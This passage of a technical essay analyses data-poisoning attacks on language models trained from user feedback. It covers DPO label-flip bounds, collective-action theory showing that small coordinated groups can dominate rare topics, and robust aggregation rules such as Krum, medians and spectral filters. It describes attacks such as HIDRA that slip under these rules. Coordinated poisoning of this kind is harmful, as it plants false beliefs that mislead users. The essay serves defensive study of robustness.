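
$$\frac{N}{B}\cdot\eta\cdot\frac{n}{N}\,g=\frac{\eta\,n}{B}\,g$$

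The total N cancels because more clean data means more steps. If the operator instead takes a fixed number of steps T at each update, however much feedback has come in, the movement is ηTng/N, which depends on the attacker's fraction of the feedback. Hillel and colleagues' forced-choice runs and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs both made one pass with batches of about 32, so from this arithmetic alone one would expect the number of poisoned examples to matter more than their fraction. An operator who caps the number of steps in each update might see a different result.

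### Flipped preference labels

Theoretical work on preference data suggests that the fraction of poisoned data matters more, at least for an ambitious attacker. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked how many false comparisons an attacker must add to an existing dataset to make the trained model match a chosen target policy, which specifies how likely the model is to give every answer to every prompt. They studied DPO and the older method of training a reward model first. Their attacker knows everything about the training and can construct any comparisons the attack requires.

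For both methods, they proved that a certain number of added comparisons is enough, and that number grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset. This suggests that misleading training on a large dataset may take a great deal of poison. It does not prove it, because a cheaper attack might exist. For DPO they also derived a minimum, which has the form

$$n_{\text{attack}}\;\ge\;C-n_{\text{honest}}$$

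Here C grows with the distance between the target and the reference model. The minimum falls as honest data accumulate, and once n_honest exceeds C it no longer constrains the attacker. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) overstate what Nika and colleagues proved when they write, in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, that such an attacker "needs" a number of pairs that scales linearly with the original dataset.

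Yang and colleagues themselves studied an attacker who adds nothing but flips existing labels, so that the rejected answer in a pair becomes the preferred one. They worked with log-linear models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed numerical features. Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer, and z the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss. The gradient from an honest pair is −β(1 − σ(z))v. After a flip it is βσ(z)v. Subtracting the first from the second gives

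$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v+\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v=\beta\,v$$

The effect of a flip is thus the same at every stage of training, and an attacker can calculate it in advance. To make the model settle on a target, the attacker needs a set of flips whose effects add up to −g†, where g† is the gradient of the honest loss at the target. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, and the paper offers two methods for searching. With features scaled to length one or less, no flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β, so the attacker needs at least

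$$K\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert}{2\beta}$$

This bound helps to reconcile the two sets of findings. The gradient g† is a sum over all the honest comparisons, plus a term that holds the model near its reference. If the operator doubles the dataset by collecting more comparisons that conflict with the target in the same way, g† roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of flips, so the attacker's share of the comparisons matters. If the new comparisons have gradients that cancel out at the target, g† does not change, and the same number of flips may still be enough. A target policy that overturns many of the model's answers is close to the first case, while a narrow falsehood that leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged is close to the second.

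Ordinary users are also more limited than this attacker, who can choose any label in the dataset. They can give dishonest labels only to the pairs the operator shows them.

In a later paper on defence, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the same researchers (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) remove the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage and then limit how far K flipped labels can shift the average gradient. For small K, this limit is proportional to K/N. To turn it into a limit on the weights, they divide by the curvature of the loss in the direction that the data cover least. If only m of the N comparisons bear on some topic, the curvature in that direction is at most proportional to m/N. Dividing K/N by m/N gives K/m, so on a rare topic the guarantee again depends on a fraction, the number of flips divided by the number of comparisons about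 that topic, and not on the size of the whole dataset.

### Why a rare topic needs few participants

A theory from outside the study of language models leads to the same conclusion more directly. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied how large a group of gig workers or consumers must be to steer a platform's algorithm by changing their own data together. They regard such groups as pursuing legitimate interests, but the mathematics applies equally to attackers.

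The group makes up a fraction α of the population. Each member alters their input x, for instance by inserting an unusual character into a résumé, and submits it with a chosen label y*. The firm trains a classifier on everybody's data. The group's success, S(α), is the proportion of inputs altered in this way that the classifier labels y*.

Two other quantities matter. The rarity ξ is the fraction of the original data that already lies among the altered inputs. The gap Δ is the largest lead that any other label has over y* on those inputs in the original data. For a classifier that always picks the most common label for each input, the bound is

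$$S(\alpha)\;\ge\;1-\xi\,\Delta\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

This is the single-group case of a theorem in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). The original paper also has a term for imperfect classifiers, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that term in 2024.

To prove this, let P*(x) be the distribution of the group's altered inputs and P₀(x) that of the original data. At an input x, the group contributes αP*(x), all labelled y*. Everyone else contributes (1 − α)P₀(x), where another label leads y* by at most Δ. The classifier must therefore choose y* wherever αP*(x) is greater than (1 − α)ΔP₀(x). Where it does not, P*(x) is at most ΔP₀(x)(1 − α)/α. Summing over the altered inputs gives a failure rate of at most ξΔ(1 − α)/α.

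The bound becomes clearer with head counts. Let a be the number of people in the group and h the number of honest people whose data lie among the same inputs. Then ξ(1 − α)/α is simply h/a, and

$$S\;\ge\;1-\Delta\,\frac{h}{a}$$

The size of the group needed does not depend on the size of the population. Suppose 50 honest users rate answers about a small company, none of them supports the false claim (so Δ = 1), and the group wants to succeed on at least 90% of the altered inputs. A group of 500 is enough, whether the service has a hundred thousand users or a hundred million. With a hundred million users, that is 0.0005% of the population.

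A much smaller group can often succeed, because the bound allows for the worst possible spread of honest data across the inputs. If everyone answers the same question, the classifier follows the most common label, and 51 attackers outvote 50 honest users. If the honest users split 30 to 20 against the claim, 11 attackers are enough. Attackers can therefore gain most where few people submit corrections and those people disagree.

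Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, training a small language model to label each one with up to ten skills. Group members inserted a rare dash every 20 words and changed the skill label. Altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or 0.5%, gave them consistent control over the model's output. When members could change the text but not the label, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, and they still could not reliably make that skill the model's top prediction. A user who can write the answer needs much less help than one who can't, as in the comparison between privileged access and the coin toss.

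The theory fits user feedback only loosely. It treats each input separately, whereas a language model applies what it learns about one company to others, which could strengthen or weaken an attack. Guarantees that allow for limited data can also be far more conservative. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives a guarantee with added terms for sampling error. In one example in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), the guarantee stays at zero until the group supplies about 6% of the data. Smaller groups may still succeed, but the theory does not guarantee it. Rival groups also interfere with each other, so Battiloro and colleagues' bound falls when several groups attach different labels to the same inputs.

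### Small models, simulated crowds and single rounds

Hillel and colleagues trained only models with seven billion weights, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. They showed that GPT-5 will play the coin-toss game, but they did not train it on the ratings. A larger model's answers about the S&P 500 might be harder to change than those of a model that accepts fake news a third of the time, but Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning.

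The crowd in *LLM Hypnosis* is also simulated. A script assembled the poisoned prompts, answers and ratings from prepared files, and the team measured separately how often a model would give the false answer. So the experiment demonstrates both steps of the attack, getting the answer and training on it, but does not run them together on live users. No honest rater contradicted the attacker, and no filter examined the data, although a few hundred prompts telling the model to flip a coin would be conspicuous. Using several phrasings worked about as well as using one, so a filter that looked for a single phrasing would not be enough.

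The team also did not test a system like Meta's, which learns from hearts through a reward model. A false claim faces another obstacle there. The reward model may learn to score it highly, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the chatbot produces, so it cannot reinforce a claim about wags if the chatbot never mentions them.

Finally, each result comes from a test run immediately after a single round of training. One of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant removed the backdoors they had planted during pretraining. A planted fact might also fade as an operator keeps updating the model. But repeated rounds could also help the attacker, because once the model sometimes gives the false answer to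 the plain question, users can reward that answer directly, without the coin toss.

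## Rules for combining many users' updates, and attackers who know the rule

The attacks described so far fed poisoned corrections into a plain average. An operator can instead use an aggregation rule whose result is harder for a minority of users to shift. Computer scientists have developed several such rules, mostly for groups of machines that train one model together, and have proved limits on how far attackers can shift the result. Those limits depend on how much honest users' updates differ. Attackers who know the rule can make their updates look like part of that normal variation, and some have defeated rules with strong proofs.

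### How a user's corrections become a vector

Suppose user i has submitted ten corrections since the last update. Averaging the ten gradients gives a vector x_i with one coordinate for each weight being trained. Let n be the number of users, f the number of attackers among them, and d the number of coordinates. The attackers' global share is then ε = f/n.

In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of the model on that user's own data and sends back only the change in the weights, which is again a vector. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, use a compact form of this change. They freeze each large weight matrix and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose scaled product is the update:

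$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{q}\,BA$$

The rank q is a small number and α is a scaling constant. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million entries, but at rank 8 the two thin matrices have 65,536 in total.

The saving matters because most robust rules need each user's vector separately, whereas ordinary training adds gradients together as it goes. For a model with eight billion weights, 10,000 separate vectors would take up 160 terabytes at two bytes per number. With ten million trainable weights, they would take up 200 gigabytes.

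Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single attacker can give a plain average any value U. The attacker sends

$$x_n=nU-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}x_i$$

and everyone else's input cancels. If nine honest users send 1 and the attacker wants an average of −5, the attacker sends −59. Fixed weights for different users do not help, because the attacker can rescale the input to match. The "Byzantine" in these titles is the computer scientists' term for a participant that may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction.

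A chatbot user can't directly submit an arbitrary vector as an update, because the operator computes the gradient from the user's text and ratings. Guarantees that hold against arbitrary vectors therefore also hold against malicious chatbot users, but these users may be unable to carry out attacks that require arbitrary vectors.

### The rules

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the users' values separately for each weight. Attackers can move it arbitrarily far only if they make up at least half of the users. The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. It drops the f lowest and f highest values, where f is the number of attackers the operator allows for, and averages the rest. It fails if there are more than f attackers. Both rules take little more computation than an average, on the order of nd operations for n users and d weights.

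The geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs:

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z-x_i\rVert$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the users' updates. Because the distances are not squared, a very remote update pulls on the result no harder than a nearby one. The median's breakdown point is one half. It has no general formula, but software can approximate it by repeated passes over the data, each taking about nd operations for n updates with d coordinates.

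Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks out one user's vector and uses it as the update. They first considered choosing the input with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers can defeat that rule together: one sends a remote vector that drags the average away, and the other sends the dragged average itself. The most tightly packed group of n − f inputs would be a safer choice, but picking 90 users out of 100 already allows about 17 trillion groups. Krum is a compromise. It gives each input a score that counts only its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, the set N(i), and selects the input with the lowest score:

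$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

Krum's proof requires n > 2f + 2, so attackers can make up at most slightly less than half of the users. Krum compares every pair of users' updates, which takes about n²d operations. MultiKrum uses the same scores but averages the m updates with the best scores, where m is often n − f.

Norm clipping discards nothing. It shrinks any vector longer than a set size C and then averages:

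$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\Big)x_i$$

When each update is clipped to length C and the results are averaged over n users, adding or removing one user moves the average by at most about 2C/n, so clipping bounds each user's influence. Strictly speaking, clipping has no breakdown point, because the average can never be longer than C, but a large group that pushes in one direction can still move it most of that distance. Centred clipping refines the method by measuring each update's length from a running estimate of the average instead of from zero. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), its guarantee requires known limits on the variance of honest updates and on the error of the first estimate, and an operator will rarely know either.

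Spectral filtering treats all the coordinates together. The software finds the direction in which the inputs vary most, the dominant eigenvector of their covariance matrix. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, it returns the average of the inputs. Otherwise it removes inputs at random, with probabilities proportional to their distance from the average along that direction, always removing the farthest. It then finds the new direction of greatest variance and repeats the test. Finding each direction exactly takes on the order of d³ operations. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, prove their guarantee for cases where attackers supply less than one twelfth of the inputs, though their version kept working in tests with up to a third.

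### Seven users and one weight

Suppose seven users each send a value for a single weight. The five honest ones send 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, which average 4, and the operator allows for two attackers. The table shows the results when both attackers send enormous values and when both send 7, the highest honest value.

| Rule | Breakdown point for large n | Cost | Attackers send 100 and 100 | Attackers send 7 and 7 |
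|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | nd | 31.4 | 4.9 |
| Clipping at 8 | none | nd | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Median (either kind) | 1/2 | nd | 6 | 6 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | share cut from each end | nd | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Krum | about 1/2 | n²d | 4 | 7 |
| MultiKrum, average of five | share left out | n²d | 4 | 6.2 |

Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then selects the value with the lowest score. This works against the enormous values. The honest 4 has neighbours at distances 2, 2 and 3, so it scores 4 + 4 + 9 = 17, the lowest of all, while each 100 scores 17,485.

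Krum does worst against the modest attack. Each of the three identical 7s now has two neighbours at distance 0 and one at distance 1, so each scores 1. Krum therefore returns 7, which is as far from the true average as any honest value. The plain average, which the first attack wrecked, is now closer to 4 than the result of any robust rule except clipping, which leaves these inputs unchanged and so gives the same result. A robust rule limits the worst damage attackers can do, but it can make a modest attack more effective.

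### Error and honest disagreement

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, express the error of a rule F in terms of how much honest users differ. If S is the set of honest users and x̄_S their average, a rule has robustness coefficient κ when

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2$$

for any inputs and any set S of n − f users. The sum on the right, divided by the number of honest users, is the honest variance added up over all coordinates. Ignoring numerical constants, the coefficients are:

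| Rule | κ | Ten attackers among 100 users | No attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | 0.14 | 0 |
| Krum | 1 + r | 1.13 | 1 |
| Either median | (1 + r)² | 1.27 | 1 |
| Lowest possible | r | 0.125 | 0 |

Here r = f/(n − 2f). In the last column, the coefficients for Krum and the medians do not fall to zero when every user is honest, which is a drawback for systems that learn from users. For example, if all users are honest, and two thirds send 0 while a third send 3, the average is 1 but the median is 0, so the updates from a third of the users have no effect on the median.

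Allouah and colleagues reduce this error with a step called nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying any rule, the operator replaces each input with the average of its n − f nearest inputs, itself included. This shrinks the differences among honest users and reduces κ to the order of f/n for all the rules in the table. In the example with seven users, mixing followed by the median changes the result under the first attack from 6 to exactly 4. Under the modest attack it gives 6.2, slightly worse than the median alone.

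The coefficient also determines how well a model can train. For gradient descent with a robust rule, Allouah and colleagues prove that training reaches weights at which the honest users' average gradient satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert^2\;\le\;4\kappa G^2+\frac{\text{constant}}{T}$$

G² is the largest honest variance at any point in training and T is the number of steps. A gradient of zero would mean that no small change could improve the model for honest users on average. More training shrinks the second term but not the first, so lasting disagreement among honest users sets a floor under the guarantee. (A later section takes up the limits that apply to every possible rule.)

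The original guarantee for Krum depends even more on agreement. It holds only if the average honest gradient is much longer than the typical distance between one honest gradient and that average. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, it must be about 21 times longer when ten of 100 users are attackers. People who correct a chatbot write about unrelated things, so their gradients probably differ from one another by far more than the length of their average. Combining many corrections into each input narrows the gap slowly, because the spread shrinks only by the square root of the number combined.

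### Why coordinate-wise rules lose a factor of √d

Suppose honest inputs have standard deviation σ in every coordinate. In any one coordinate, a share ε of attackers can shift a median or trimmed mean by as much as about √ε·σ. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, explain how these small shifts build up. The coordinates are at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem the total shift is

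$$\sqrt{d\cdot\varepsilon\sigma^2}=\sqrt{\varepsilon d}\;\sigma$$

If 1% of users are attackers and the model has a million weights, the attack shifts each weight by 0.1σ and the model as a whole by 100σ. Sampling noise among 10,000 honest users shifts the average by only about 10σ overall. The attackers can therefore move the model about ten times as far as chance would without making any single weight look unusual.

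Spectral filtering catches this attack because the attackers' vectors all lie in the same direction, along one diagonal. To shift the average by δ, a share ε of the inputs must sit about δ/ε away from the honest average. That adds about

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2=\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance in that direction. If the filter keeps the variance in every direction below a constant multiple of σ², then δ cannot exceed a constant multiple of √ε·σ, however many weights the model has. In the example this is about 0.1σ, a thousandth of what the coordinate-wise rules allow.

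Allouah and colleagues' coefficients contain no √d, even for the coordinate-wise median, but this does not contradict Choudhary and colleagues' result. Allouah and colleagues measure honest disagreement by its total over all coordinates, which is dσ² here, and the square root of this total already contains the √d. Choudhary and colleagues use the variance in the most variable direction. In their momentum paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues use a third measure, the distance between the two honest inputs that are farthest apart, and find an extra factor of √d or 2√(n − f), whichever is smaller. A claim that a guarantee is "independent of dimension" means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

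### MultiKrum and the meaning of "optimal"

Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum to Krum, because averaging many inputs wastes less information than selecting one. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, set out to justify the preference. They define κ* as the smallest coefficient that works for a given rule on every possible set of inputs. For MultiKrum with m = n − f they prove

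$$\kappa^\star\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^{2}$$

and, when fewer than a third of users are attackers, κ* ≥ 4f/(n − 2f). With ten attackers among 100 users, these bounds place MultiKrum between 0.5 and 2.6. The paper's bounds for Krum are 1.2 and 6.6. The ranges overlap, so the proof makes MultiKrum's advantage plausible without establishing it at this size. The word "optimal" in the paper's subtitle describes the definition of κ*, which is as tight as such a definition can be. It does not mean that MultiKrum is the best possible rule.

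The example behind the lower bound could easily arise among people who correct a chatbot. Suppose f users send −1, another f send slightly less than 1, and everyone else sends 0. MultiKrum discards the users at −1 because they are slightly farther from 0. If those users were honest and the users near 1 were attackers, the rule has discarded a real minority and kept every attacker. With ten users in each of the outer groups and 80 at 0, the honest users' average is about −0.11, but MultiKrum returns about 0.11.

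Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a robustness guarantee in 2022 for a variant of MultiKrum with the same scoring, though Bareilles and colleagues call their own later result the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. The 2022 guarantee is measured against the distance between the two honest inputs that are farthest apart. The square of that distance is at most 2(n − f) times the honest variance, so the two upper bounds can be compared in the same units. With ten attackers among 100 users, the new bound is much lower (2.6 against 9.4), but with a single attacker the old one is lower (0.08 against 1.33). The new bound approaches 1 as the attackers' share falls to zero, although the true coefficient is zero when there are no attackers, because MultiKrum then averages everyone.

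### Small shifts inside the honest spread

The best-known attack on these rules comes from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch and colleagues, 2019). The attackers estimate the average and standard deviation of the honest updates in each coordinate, then all send the average shifted by some multiple of that deviation. Farhadkhani and colleagues used a multiple of one when they tested the attack. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about a third of them lie farther from the average than that, so the attackers' values don't look like outliers.

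Krum is especially vulnerable because attackers who submit the same vector lower each other's scores. If the d coordinates of honest updates vary independently with variance σ², two honest users are typically at a squared distance of 2dσ². An attacker who is one standard deviation from the honest mean in every coordinate is at the same distance from an honest user, but at distance zero from the other attackers. With 100 users and ten attackers, an honest user's score is the sum of 88 distances of 2dσ². An attacker's score includes only 79 such distances, because the other nine neighbours are fellow attackers, so Krum selects the attackers' vector.

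*Fall of Empires* describes a second attack, in which attackers send a short vector pointing opposite to the honest average. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' version, each attacker sends −0.1 times that average. When honest gradients are noisy and their average is short, this vector lies near the middle of them, so a rule that selects a central input may choose it and move training slowly backwards.

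Farhadkhani and colleagues counter both attacks with momentum. Each honest user's machine sends a running average of its own gradients:

$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t$$

With β = 0.9, this eventually cuts the random part of the standard deviation to about 23% of its former size, so attackers have less random variation in which to hide malicious updates. In image-recognition experiments with four attacks, robust rules worked best with momentum, and either one alone did poorly against some of the attacks. The method suits machines that contribute at every step, but few chatbot users do. Averaging over time also reduces only the chance variation in what one person submits, not lasting disagreement between people.

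Attackers can also tailor their inputs to the other rules. They bias a trimmed mean by placing their values at the edge of the honest range in every coordinate. They counter clipping by keeping their vectors just under the size limit and pointing them all in the same direction.

### The attack on high-dimensional filters

Spectral filtering held up well against these earlier attacks, but only in a form that the theory did not describe. Programmers cut each vector into chunks of about 1,000 coordinates and filter each chunk separately, because filtering the whole vector takes too long. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the direction of greatest variance for 10,000 coordinates takes about 150 seconds on one processor core. The time grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, so a million would take nearly five years.

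Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack on this shortcut, called HIDRA. Within each chunk, all the attackers send the same vector, at a distance z from the honest average. This adds about ε(1 − ε)z² to the variance in that direction. The attackers choose the largest z that keeps the variance below the filter's threshold, so the filter removes nobody. One common threshold is √20 times the honest variance. With 20% attackers, z can then be about 4.6σ, which shifts the chunk's average by about 0.9σ. The shifts combine across chunks, so the total error again grows with √d. For a model with a million weights, split into 1,000 chunks, the combined shift is nearly 30σ.

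In several of Choudhary and colleagues' tests with 20% attackers, the HIDRA attack reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks on the same filters had reduced it by less than 5%. HIDRA pushes the average update towards zero so that the model learns nothing, but attackers can use the same method to push the average in any direction they choose.

They also argue that the bottleneck is hard to remove. For certain sets of inputs, a fast rule with a dimension-free guarantee would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance, a problem mathematicians have studied for decades.

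Lee and colleagues' method, RandEigen, avoids the chunks by randomly projecting each vector onto a much smaller space. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that this approximately preserves the distances between vectors. For a model with 134 million weights, the projected vectors have about 1,900 coordinates, few enough to filter together. RandEigen needs no threshold. It stops when the greatest variance stops falling from one round to the next, or when it has removed a share 5ε of the vectors. Its running time is quasi-linear, meaning that it grows only slightly faster than nd, the size of the data. In Lee and colleagues' image tests, one round took about 2.5 seconds, compared with 37 for the chunked filter.

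When 20% of users were attackers using HIDRA, a model that recognises handwritten digits reached 93.4% accuracy under RandEigen and 9.8%, about chance, under the chunked filter. BERT, a small language model trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, reached 92.7% under RandEigen and 43.7% under the chunked filter. But HIDRA exploits chunks and fixed thresholds, and RandEigen has neither, so these tests show that RandEigen withstands an attack designed for older filters, which is easier than withstanding one designed for RandEigen.

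The proof is also weaker than the phrase "near-optimal bias" suggests. It limits the expected error to β times the honest standard deviation in the most variable direction, where

$$\beta=\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+2\right)$$

The filter's proven limit grows as the attackers become fewer, from about 116 when their share is one twelfth to about 900 when it is 1%. Setting constants aside, the limit for a coordinate-wise rule with 1% attackers is √(0.01d), where d is the number of trainable weights. This stays below 900 until d reaches about 80 million. For a small added module, the filter's proven guarantee is therefore no better than that of coordinate-wise rules, which take less computation, although the filter did far better in practice than its proof guarantees.

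### The dispute about realistic attackers

Most of these experiments assume a large share of attackers. Twenty per cent of a popular chatbot's users would be tens of millions of accounts. In 2022 Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that such tests exaggerate the danger. They found that poisoning did little harm in production-scale federated learning when attackers made up a realistic share of users, even if the defences were simple. They focused on attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy.

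Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, reply to that paper, which they cite as arguing that attackers who send arbitrary vectors are unrealistic. They study systems in which each user has a personal model tied to a shared one, with convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. If an attacker in such a system can steer the shared model to some target by sending made-up gradients that settle towards a fixed vector, then some dataset can also steer it there, to any desired accuracy. An attacker who can only submit data is therefore as dangerous in this setting as one who sends those gradients directly.

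The theorem is of limited use to someone attacking a chatbot, because a language model's loss is not convex and most chatbots do not train a personal model for each user. The attacker must also be able to submit as much data as the construction requires, so a cap on corrections per account could block the attack. The paper's strongest evidence on the number of attackers is that Facebook reported removing around six billion fake accounts in 2019. A platform can face about as many fake accounts as real users, though the figure counts accounts that Facebook caught.

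Later work has not settled the question of scale. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which 5% of participants were enough for an effective attack, but their own experiments used only 100 simulated participants for images and 20 for BERT, where 5% is a single attacker. Li and colleagues have since tested a filter on larger language models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, and report 1.21% higher accuracy than existing defences on tasks that sort news stories and questions by topic. None of these experiments reproduces a service with millions of users and a tiny fraction of attackers, so Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion about overall accuracy still stands, though lowering overall accuracy is the least likely goal for someone poisoning a chatbot.

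### When the goal is one false belief

Overall accuracy does not reveal a narrow attack. When Lee and colleagues trained the digit model without a defence, a targeted attack made it misclassify the chosen examples every time, but its overall accuracy was 95.1%, slightly higher than the 94.5% it reached with no attack. A hidden trigger planted in BERT also worked every time, while accuracy stayed at 94%.

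RandEigen reduced the success rates of these two attacks to 10% and 6.6%. It did equally well in a setting closer to a chatbot's, where attackers could alter only the training data and supplied less than 5% of it. There, the success rate of an attack on one subgroup of images fell from 93% to 3.1%. The filter worked in each case because the poisoned examples produced gradients far from the rest. Lee and colleagues warn that it might miss an attack that barely shifts each update.

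Poisoned ratings might well be of this kind. The insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' attack differed from ordinary code by a single setting, and their results do not show whether a filter would have detected it.

The guarantees also measure the wrong quantity for this purpose. They limit the length of the shift in the weights, whereas a small shift Δθ changes the log-probability of a false answer y to a question x by about

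$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

The harm from a shift in the average depends on its direction as well as its length, and attackers can put all of the shift the filter allows into the one direction that favours the falsehood. Honest users who never mention the subject will hardly vary in that direction, but the filter's variance limit is based on the direction in which honest users vary most. If the honest standard deviation is σ there and 0.01σ in the attackers' direction, attackers who make up 1% of users can still shift the average by about 0.1σ without exceeding the limit. That is ten times the honest standard deviation in their direction.

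The attackers' global share is also misleading. In the earlier example of the small company, it was 0.1%, well within what every rule in this section except the plain average tolerates, but the attackers' local share was two thirds.

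## When only a few users correct a topic

Attackers can easily become the majority on a topic, because most topics attract hardly any corrections. Suppose ten of a service's 1,000 users are attackers. They make up 1% of users, which all the robust rules in the previous section can tolerate. But if all ten correct the model on one topic and only four honest users do, the attackers make up 10 of the 14 users correcting it, or 71%. The median's breakdown point is one half, so the attackers decide the result on this topic.

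Four honest corrections would be a lot for an obscure topic. Users in Meta's study gave one heart per thousand messages, and at that rate a topic would have to come up in 4,000 answers to get four hearts.

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) treat this as a voting problem where only a few people score each item in a huge collection, such as videos or papers under review. An item corresponds to a topic here, and a score to a correction expressed as a number. *Secure stats*, a set of slides from Calicarpa, where co-author Lê-Nguyên Hoang works, gives the extreme case. Nobody reviews most items on the web, so if one malicious voter scores such an item, the median is whatever that voter submits. Allouah and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold even then.

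### Limiting what one user can do

Their security property is bounded influence, which they call L-Lipschitz resilience. Let θ stand for everyone's scores, with blanks where a user gave none, and let V_a(θ) be the combined score of item a. A rule has bounded influence L if

$$|V_a(\theta)-V_a(\theta_{-n})|\le L$$

for every possible θ, every user n and every item a, where θ₋ₙ is the same set of scores without user n's. Removing attackers one at a time shows that F of them can shift an item's score by at most F·L. This limit depends on how many attackers there are, not on their share, so it holds even if no honest user has scored the item. It also applies to each item separately. Ten attackers who score 500 items can shift all 500 by the full amount.

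An operator can also weight accounts differently. An account's influence is then at most L times its weight, so ten new accounts with a weight of 0.1 each have the same combined limit as one established account with a weight of 1.

Neither the average nor the median has this property. One user can move the average to any value. The median fails when only one person has scored the item, and it can also fail with many users if the honest ones are evenly split. Suppose 500 honest users submit 0 and 500 submit 1,000. Any number between the two is then a median, and the paper's convention is to take the one closest to zero. If one attacker also submits 1,000, the median jumps from 0 to 1,000. The gap between the two groups can be any size, so no fixed L limits the jump.

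### The regularized median

The quadratically regularized median (QrMed) adds one term to the formula for the ordinary median:

$$\mathrm{QrMed}_L(\theta)=\arg\min_z\left[\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n|z-\theta_n|\right]$$

The sum covers the users who scored the item. We can picture z as an object on a line. Each user pulls it towards their own score with a force of one, however far away that score is. The added term acts like a spring that pulls it back to zero with a force of z/L.

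In the running example, suppose L is 0.1, the ten attackers submit 1,000, and the four honest users submit 0. The net pull towards 1,000 is 10 − 4 = 6. The spring balances this pull where z/0.1 = 6, so the result is z = 0.6.

We can use the same picture to prove that no user can move the result by more than L. Removing one user changes the total pull at any point by at most one. The spring's pull changes by 1/L for each unit that z moves, and changes in the other users' pulls never offset this. Moving z by L or less is therefore always enough to restore the balance.

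The table compares four rules at L = 0.1, one of which is explained below. It shows the attack and a case in which all 14 users are honest and submit the high score. The last two columns repeat both cases with 1 in place of 1,000.

| Rule | Ten attackers submit 1,000, four honest users 0 | 14 honest users submit 1,000 | Ten attackers submit 1, four honest users 0 | 14 honest users submit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
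| Average | 714 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Median | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Regularized median | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Lipschitz-robustified mean | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.7 |

The second column shows the drawback of this protection. When 14 honest users all submit 1,000, the regularized median moves only to 1.4, and it would take 10,000 users in full agreement to bring it to 1,000. The formula treats true and false corrections the same way, so it slows both.

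Allouah and colleagues also prove that the regularized median always has the same sign as the ordinary median and is never farther from zero. In the attack, the result is still positive, so the attackers have chosen its direction and the rule has limited only how far it is from zero. The choice of zero also matters, because zero is the result when nobody votes. If zero stands for the model's current answer and that answer is false, attackers who want to keep it can submit 0, and each of them cancels one honest correction.

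### An average with the same limit

A median also discards information, since it ignores how far each score lies from the middle. The Lipschitz-robustified mean (LrMean) becomes an ordinary average once enough people vote, but still limits each user's influence to L. It clips every score to an interval and averages the results:

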